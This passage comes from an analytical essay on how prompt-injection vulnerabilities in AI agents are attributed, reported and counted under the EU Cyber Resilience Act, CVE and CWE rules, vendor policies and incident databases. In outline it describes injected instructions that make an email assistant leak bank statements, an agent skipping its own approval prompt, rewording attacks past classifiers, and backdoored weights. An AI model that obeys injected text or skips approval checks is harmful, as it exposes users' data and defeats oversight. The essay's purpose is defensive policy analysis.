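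If criminals used the email assistant to steal bank statements, its developer could not avoid the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities by blaming the model. A manufacturer must still report a vulnerability that comes from another company's component if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The developer might instead claim that the assistant behaved as designed, so there was no vulnerability to report. That argument is harder to make against the separate duty to report severe incidents, at least when the harm is serious.

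The act also requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, unless they can confirm that this party already knows. Every major model developer knows that its models sometimes obey injected instructions, so a manufacturer might argue that it has nothing new to report. If that reading is right, the act will do little to help model developers learn which attacks are working against their customers.

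How the act applies to language models is unsettled. The Commission's guidance is not binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, and further guidance on its overlap with the EU's AI Act may follow. The rule that the company assembling the product is its manufacturer seems secure. It is much less clear whether a tendency in a model's weights counts as a vulnerability in a component, or how much due diligence a developer must do on a model when nobody can guarantee that it will resist injection. Models with freely published weights may have no upstream manufacturer, because software supplied free under an open-source licence is often not "placed on the market", but some of these models may not meet the act's definition of open source.

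### Who ends up with the cost

Application developers and model companies accuse each other of choosing the diagnosis that leaves the other side to fix the problem. A developer who blames the model can leave the agent's permissions broad and wait for a better model. If a model company blames the application, it can keep selling the same model and tell customers to be careful. One way to test the accusation is to check whether companies neglect the layer they control.

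Salesforce, Amazon and GitLab all changed their own software, so the public repairs don't show application developers waiting for model developers to act. But developers who did nothing are missing from this evidence because they released no patch. After December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make waiting harder to defend for products within its scope.

The leading model companies still train their models against injections. OpenAI retrained models against adaptive attackers even though its enterprise guide holds whoever deploys an agent responsible for the outcome, and attack success rates fell sharply between Anthropic's models. The rules on which flaws these companies will pay for give more support to the charge that they shift responsibility to customers. In early 2026, Microsoft's bounty event for its office assistant excluded flaws in insecurely designed agents that customers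 had built with its tools, as well as flaws that Microsoft addressed only by changing the documentation. Excluding customers' insecure designs is fair if the tools make a secure design reasonably easy. But when Microsoft changes only the documentation, every customer has to find and follow the new advice.

Responsibility shifts most clearly to users when one company makes both the model and the application. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. In Guan's case, a flaw that Anthropic rated close to the maximum severity led to a documentation change. For users who didn't read the change, it made little difference whether the flaw was in the model or the application. Guan received $100, the same amount that Anthropic's May 2026 rules set for reports that lead to a documentation change.

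Users reasonably bear some of this responsibility. A programmer who turns on automatic edits has traded safety for speed, and Anthropic can't know whether a downloaded project came from a colleague or an attacker. But users can take responsibility only for a risk that the product discloses and lets them refuse. Claude Code's old dialog met both conditions by warning that the project could run code and letting the user open it with the servers turned off. By the cost test, Anthropic is better placed to list a project's servers in its dialog than each user is to inspect the settings files by hand.

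## How vulnerabilities and incidents are counted

Suppose one model runs inside 50 products. Attackers can make 20 of those products leak data by injecting the right instructions, and three leaks happen over a year. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether to count one vulnerability, 20 or none. Under most definitions, the three leaks are three incidents, provided somebody notices them.

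The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* cover such cases for the public CVE list. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to issue identifiers, has to determine whether there is a secure way to use the model. Each of the 20 products gets its own identifier if there is, and all 20 share one if there isn't. A CNA that can't tell should issue 20 separate identifiers. The products get no identifiers if the CNA decides that obeying a stranger's text is normal behaviour for a model, or if all 20 run on their vendors' servers and the vendors don't issue identifiers for such flaws.

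The 30 products that don't leak show that a secure design exists only if they do work comparable to that of the products that leak. If they were spelling checkers that never read text from strangers, they would not show that an email assistant can be secure.

Real cases are more complicated. Suppose that 12 of the 20 leaky products are online services and eight are programs that customers install. Five of the eight share an open-source harness with a missing check, and the other three each have their own faulty code. The rules allow only one identifier for products that share the vulnerable code, so the eight programs get four identifiers in total.

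| Rule applied | Vulnerabilities | Incidents per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw in the model, shared by every product | 1 | 3 |
| One flaw for each insecure product | 20 | 0.15 |
| Installed programs only, with shared code counted once | 4 | 0.75 |
| Model behaviour is not a vulnerability | 0 | Undefined |

The facts are the same in every row, so the ratio in the last column depends only on the rule. Repairs don't lower the total. If retraining made 18 of the 20 products safe, the CNAs would add the fix to their records, but the records would stay on the list.

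### What a CVE record has to contain

A CVE record must identify at least one affected or possibly affected product by details such as supplier, name, version or date. It must give the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe the vulnerability in prose, and link to at least one public source other than the record itself. It should also list any fixed versions.

The CVE Program's rules do not exclude language models, which have a supplier, a name and usually a version. They also forbid CNAs from deciding a case solely on whether the technology is AI or runs in the cloud. But a CVE record should distinguish its vulnerability from similar ones, and "follows 2% of injected instructions" would describe many models if only the percentage were changed. The rules also set no threshold above which a model counts as vulnerable, so it is unclear whether a retrained model that follows 0.2% is a fixed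 version.

Under another rule, CNAs should not count bypassing an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This clearly covers an attacker who rewords an injection until a classifier misses it. A model's maker could try to stretch the rule to cover training, by arguing that training is an imperfect mitigation and that defeating it is therefore not a vulnerability. An earlier version of the rule, 4.0, gave a different example of an exception: a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. That example put vendors at more risk if they advertised protection against known injections.

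The CNA whose scope fits best, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to decide whether to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme must decide. If the flaw is private and the vendor says there is no vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure. Aonan Guan, whose reports to Anthropic, Google and GitHub led to payments but no identifiers, could have used the route for public flaws after publishing. The rules now also require CNAs to accept requests for identifiers without imposing terms that restrict the assignment or publication of a record, and a vendor that offers no way to make such a request loses its right to decide first.

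### Guidance that remains a draft

The CVE Program formed a working group on AI in August 2024. The group surveyed its members about which cases should receive an identifier, and *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) describes the results as "surprisingly mixed" without giving figures. The members were specialists working on this question, so if they disagreed about individual cases, different CNAs have probably been counting similar flaws differently.

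On 18 February 2025 the group published a blog post on identifiers and records for AI-related vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the post included suggestions from a sister group that works on the catalogue of weaknesses. According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, the working group concluded early on that a prompt injection should generally not receive an identifier if it only bypasses a detector, but can receive one if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposure of personal data.

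The flaw in the email assistant that leaks bank statements is clearly eligible for an identifier under this distinction. The contract reader, which told its user that a two-year contract was cancellable at any time, is harder to classify. It exposed nothing and took no forbidden action, so a CNA could treat the attack as a failure of detection and issue no identifier. Yet this is the case where all four tests located the flaw in the model. If CNAs decide such cases this way, the flaws that are most clearly the model's will be among the least likely to appear on the list.

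By late May 2025, a working draft of more detailed guidance was circulating, and the CVE Program (2025) was planning tags to mark records as AI-related. According to later program minutes, the group also collected a sample of existing AI-related CVEs and expected a first draft of a playbook for assigning identifiers by 7 July.

When the board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The draft covered prompt injection and bugs in which loading a model file runs malicious code. The CVE Program recorded that board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish a white paper or a blog post. The program appears not to have published a final version since.

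The group's finding supports the view that the application is at fault, but perhaps less than it seems to. If the finding is based on existing CVE records, it covers only flaws that had already met rules about affected products and versions. Application flaws meet those rules easily, but a tendency in a model's weights rarely does.

### Should a model ever get a CVE?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model should almost never be assigned a CVE. The post sorts proposals for model CVEs into three kinds. Some concern flaws in the software that loads or serves the model, and the CVE should name that software. Others, such as tampered weights, concern supply-chain problems that have their own tracking methods. The rest concern statistical behaviours common to machine learning, such as the tendency to memorise training data and susceptibility to hostile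 inputs. NVIDIA would leave these to application designers.

For any remaining case, NVIDIA asks two questions:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. It compares the model to a database that runs an attacker's injected SQL query exactly as designed. Its one exception is a model whose training data somebody deliberately poisoned so that a hidden trigger makes it misbehave. The backdoor is then in specific weight files, which users can identify and stop using. The CVE rules fit this exception because they let CNAs treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

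NVIDIA makes frameworks as well as models, and under this argument more CVEs would be assigned to frameworks, so the argument can't be dismissed as the company protecting its own models. Keller notes that bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server received ordinary CVE records and patches.

NVIDIA's comparison with a database is the weak point in its argument. A database that runs a query is working as intended, but makers train their models to give instructions in tool returns no authority, so a model that obeys them is not. NVIDIA also uses a shortened version of the CVE definition, which omits violations of an explicit or implicit security policy. Under the full definition, a model that breaks its maker's published ranking of instruction sources could satisfy the first question.

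Attack success rates differ too much between models for the problem to be merely a known class of attacks under a new name. In the Gray Swan competition, they ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models in the same scenarios. Knowing each model's rate would help a developer choose between two models.

The maintainers of the CWE weakness catalogue also reject the idea that a flaw must be in code. Their category *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, added in April 2026, explains that most weaknesses describe insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data, as it does in machine learning. This answers the objection that model weights are only static files of numbers. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* goes further by calling for new AI vulnerability standards within trusted frameworks like the CVE Program, arguing that this would suit the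 industry's focus and needs.

NVIDIA is still right that a CVE identifier would be a clumsy way to record an attack's success rate. A CVE record marks each version as affected or unaffected, and every current model would be affected to some degree. A published rate for each version, with the attacks and settings used, would give developers more information. This is a reason to record model flaws in another form, but it doesn't show that they aren't flaws.

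### Services that fix flaws without a number

If model behaviour doesn't count as a vulnerability, many of the vulnerabilities in the worked example won't be counted as application flaws either, because a large share of AI products run on their vendors' servers.

OpenAI issues CVE identifiers for its own products. Under its policy of 20 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), it generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that require users to act, but generally not to server-side issues. The policy excludes model safety problems such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. It doesn't mention indirect prompt injection, so a leak caused by such an attack might qualify for an identifier if it affected a program on the user's computer.

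The policy also covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. The attack that made the Atlas browser agent send a resignation letter came from OpenAI's own automated attacker, so it would probably not have counted, even though Atlas is a program that people install.

Leaving out server-side flaws is sensible in one respect, because an identifier helps customers find out whether they need to update, and they have nothing to update when the vendor repairs its own server. But the CVE rules recommend an identifier for any flaw that could cause significant harm, even if nobody outside the vendor has to act, and they include a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE identifier although it repaired the flaw on its own servers. A similar flaw in ChatGPT might have received none. Keller cites seven reported ChatGPT flaws,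 which attackers might use to leak personal data, as examples of a kind that typically gets no identifier.

Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that the designation covers services as well as software. Anthropic can therefore assign CVE IDs to flaws in its hosted products, but the designation does not show how often it will. If Anthropic's CVE total rises above OpenAI's in the next few years, the difference between their policies will be one of the first explanations to check.

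Each of these exclusions is defensible, but together they can keep a flaw off the list. Under NVIDIA's argument, the flaw belongs to the application rather than the model, and a policy like OpenAI's then excludes it because the application runs on a server.

### What type of flaw is it?

Each record should also carry a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which makes it possible to count vulnerabilities by type. The label for prompt injection is CWE-1427. But according to guidance reproduced by CIRCL, another label may be more accurate if the product's mistake was to build prompts from a third-party source that it should not have trusted at all, as may happen in indirect prompt injection.

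A count of CWE-1427 records can miss some attacks through tools, and it also includes attacks of other kinds. CIRCL's listing had 29 records in mid-November 2026, ten more than the GCVE listing mentioned earlier, though the gap may only reflect when each was compiled. One of the two most recent records concerns OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product in which a logged-in user can type a chat message that makes the assistant reveal its system prompt. The attacker is the user, and no tool return is involved. The other concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program, and carries a second label for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data, so adding the totals for the two labels would count it twice.

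The DeepSeek-Reasonix record also has four severity scores, because the scoring system has changed over the years. The scores range from 5.3 under the newest version to 7.5 under the oldest. The usual threshold for high severity is 7.0, so whether the flaw is counted as a serious vulnerability depends on which score the analyst uses.

An attack on the email assistant could reasonably receive several labels. CWE-1427 fits if the fault was in how the harness built the input. CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output, fits if the fault was in executing the model's tool call without a check. An older label for missing authorisation might fit better than either. The choice depends on which step the analyst regards as the root cause, so any count based on these labels already reflects analysts' judgements about whether the fault lay with the model or the application.

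MITRE acknowledged in an April 2026 note that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, because recent research has concentrated on the attacks. It added that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities ultimately come from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. The note appears in CWE-1446, a category that groups four AI-specific weaknesses for browsing. CWE prohibits using the category to label real vulnerabilities, so nobody can get a total for AI-specific flaws by looking up CWE-1446.

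### A study of 128,000 records

Without a reliable label, researchers have to classify the records themselves. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, did this for about 128,000 CVEs disclosed between 2021 and 2025, using language-model agents in an actor-critic design, where one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. The agents sorted each record as unrelated to AI, a traditional vulnerability in the AI supply chain, or an adversarial attack on AI. They then matched the adversarial attacks to a NIST taxonomy of such attacks.

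About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were traditional flaws in AI software (1.05% of all records), and one third involved adversarial attacks (0.52%, or about 670). Disclosures involving adversarial attacks increased from 2024. Some categories in NIST's taxonomy had few records, and Maugeri concludes that current disclosure practices capture adversarial threats poorly.

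The small percentages make the result sensitive to mistakes. If the agents had wrongly placed 0.1% of the unrelated records in the adversarial group, they would have added about 126 false entries to a group of 670. An error rate of 1% would have added more false entries than the group contained. The boundary between the two AI groups is also uncertain for flaws in agents. The Strands flaw that let a model skip its own approval prompt was an ordinary missing check, but an attacker would exploit it through an injection.

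The two-to-one ratio reflects only the flaws that people reported and CNAs accepted, so it can't settle whether AI systems have more flaws in their software than in their models. Many vendors also make reporting difficult. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that only 64% had a channel for disclosing vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Model providers were the most likely to mention them, while many application providers had generic policies that didn't cover AI security. Someone who finds an ordinary software bug knows what to call it and often where to send it, unlike someone who finds an injection that works 8% of the time.

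### What counts as an incident

Incident databases are organized around events rather than products, so they avoid some of these problems. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from press reports, defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD, whose monitor gathers news articles automatically, counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm. It classifies events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards.

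Suppose that, besides the three leaks in the worked example, an approval prompt stopped a fourth just before the data left. The AI Incident Database could record four incidents, while the OECD would count three incidents and one hazard under its definitions. Both would probably record fewer, because they depend on somebody noticing an event and publishing it, and users never see the most successful injections.

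The boundary between one incident and the next is also unclear. If a single email worm spread through 1,000 assistants, a database that groups reports of the same event would probably have one entry, while each affected company might log its own. A count of three could therefore cover three lost documents or three attacks with thousands of victims.

For each incident, the AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer of the system, its alleged deployer and the parties allegedly harmed. These fields show who was involved, but not whose flaw it was. When one company makes both the model and the application, as with Claude for Chrome, the developer and deployer fields contain the same name and can't be used to distinguish the two layers. Some entries also list a technical cause from a separate classification scheme, which lets annotators mark the cause as known or only possible. They often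 have to mark it as possible, because news stories about, for example, a leaked bank statement seldom include details such as whether the harness tagged the email correctly.

The *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) taxonomy is narrower, covering only AI security incidents, which keeps break-ins apart from other kinds of harm. That separation matters when measuring trends. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reported AI incidents are mostly about content safety, whereas vendors' policies and academic research concentrate on technical flaws. The total number of AI incidents could therefore double because of harmful chatbot answers, with no change in attacks through tools.

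### Attempts, detections and harm

Field data on injections can describe any stage between an attacker's first attempt and a victim's loss, and headlines often fail to mention which.

| What is counted | What adds one to the count | What can change the count when attacks do not |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Text on a web page or in an email that looks like an instruction to an AI | Where researchers look, and for which phrases |
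| Detections | A safeguard that flags a tool return | A new classifier, or more customers |
| Hijacks | An agent that issues a tool call for the attacker | More complete logs |
| Harm | A victim who loses something and finds out | Press interest, or a new duty to report |

Surveys of injected text on the public web, such as Google's from April 2026, belong in the first row. They can show that people are planting instructions, and perhaps what those people want, but not how many agents read the pages or obeyed the instructions. A page may also contain such text as a joke, as a researcher's test or as a request for AI crawlers to stay away. In the earlier formula, such a survey gives some information about *N*, the number of injections that reach an agent, but none about *p* or *q*.

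Detections are even easier to misread, because injections are rare among the texts an agent handles. Suppose a company scans ten million tool returns a month, and 1,000 contain an injected instruction. Its classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it reports about 10,900 detections a month, of which only 900 are real. If an update halves the false alarm rate, monthly detections fall to about 5,900. Anyone who treats detections as a count of attacks would conclude that attacks had fallen by 46% in a month, although the attacks had not changed.

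Vulnerability records contain a little evidence about real attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds an exploitation status to many CVE records. For both OpsTree REMS and DeepSeek-Reasonix the status is "poc", meaning that a working demonstration is public but CISA has not recorded attackers using it. CISA also keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which had 1,685 entries in late August 2026. That is about half a percent of the CVE list, which had 327,000 records that spring according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). But a flaw needs a CVE identifier to enter the catalogue, so an injection against a hosted service can't appear there if it has no identifier.

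### Which trends the counts can support

The total number of CVEs has risen sharply, but this is poor evidence that software has become more dangerous. Epoch AI (2026) found that more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were published in June as in any month before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI had since begun using such models to search important software for flaws. Most of the newly published bugs were presumably already in the software. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers by August, probably a record for a single CVE Numbering Authority, so a change in one organisation's workload can affect the total.

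The CVE list doesn't keep pace with discovery either. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects by 2 November, but its findings had received only 230 CVE records, about one for every 22 vulnerabilities disclosed, and 503 GitHub advisories. These are ordinary software flaws found with AI, not attacks on agents. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ben Edwards of Empirical Security pointed out that findings become records only after human review and coordination. Jerry Gamblin, of the same company, argued that the list exists to name vulnerabilities and that exploitation and repair are better measures of risk than the size of the list.

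A rise in records under CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, since 2024 would be hard to interpret because earlier flaws had no such label. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024. The choice of date also matters because there are so few records. GitLab's first documented injection flaw, CVE-2024-3303, has a 2024 identifier, but GCVE's listing dates the record to February 2025.

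The counts also can't show whether more of the flaws lie in models or in applications. Vendors' policies exclude much of what models do, and the records are designed for products with versions and patches. A list compiled this way would contain mostly application flaws even if models caused most of the harm. Under these rules, a model would have no CVEs even if it followed every injected instruction.

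The 29 records under CWE-1427 are enough to show that this kind of flaw recurs in unrelated products, because missing records could only raise the number of real cases. Repeated records for one product, as with GitLab and Strands, show that a repair did not end the problem. A single vendor's records can also reveal a trend if its products, policy and the effort spent finding flaws stay roughly the same, though few AI companies have met those conditions for long.

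*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures exploitation by whether evidence of an attack appeared within 60 or 90 days of a CVE's publication. It includes only CVEs that had been public for the whole period. Otherwise, the newest flaws would look safer because attackers had had less time to use them. When several finders share credit for a CVE, the study divides that credit among them so that each CVE still counts once.

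A better way to learn whether agents are becoming safer would be to test the same 50 products each year, giving equally skilled attackers the same budget. Researchers could publish how many products leaked data and which model and safeguards each one used. If the number of leaking products fell from 20 to 10, that would be evidence of improvement regardless of how many CVE identifiers had been issued. Retesting the products with the previous year's model, where vendors still offer it, would show how much of the improvement came from the newer model.
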